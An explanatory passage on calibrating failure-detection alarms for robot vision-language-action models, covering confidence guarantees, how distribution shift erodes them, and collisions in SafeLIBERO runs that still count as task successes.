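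To limit missed failures, an engineer needs failed runs that are representative of future failures. Podolinsky and colleagues use successful and failed runs to look for an alarm threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps false alarms within a limit and achieves a minimum rate of timely detection. In 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limits chosen, no threshold met both requirements, so the method returned none. In the other experiments, both limits held on new runs of familiar tasks.

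A distribution shift weakens both kinds of guarantee. Suppose 10% of successful calibration runs score above the alarm threshold of 0.8, and 40% score above 0.7. If the lighting in a new factory raises every score by 0.1, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 40%. An operator would notice the extra alarms quickly. If the lighting instead lowers the scores of failing runs, the alarm misses more failures, and operators may not notice until one causes harm.

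On unseen tasks, the method of Podolinsky and colleagues met its false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of the experiments where it gave a threshold, and its detection limit in 57% to 90%. Ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm limits in at most 21% of experiments. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method because it excludes the difficult cases where that method gave no threshold. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise limits its guarantee to successful runs in familiar conditions and relies on experiments for everything else.

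These alarms also predict task failure, not harm. In the SafeLIBERO tests by Wilkinson and colleagues, π0.5 alone completed 49.1% of its tasks but only 18.3% without a collision, so nearly two-thirds of its successful runs included one. An engineer who calibrated an alarm on all the successful runs would set the threshold so high that many of these collisions would not trigger it. If the alarm sounded just before a collision and the robot still completed the task, the usual scoring would count it as a false alarm.
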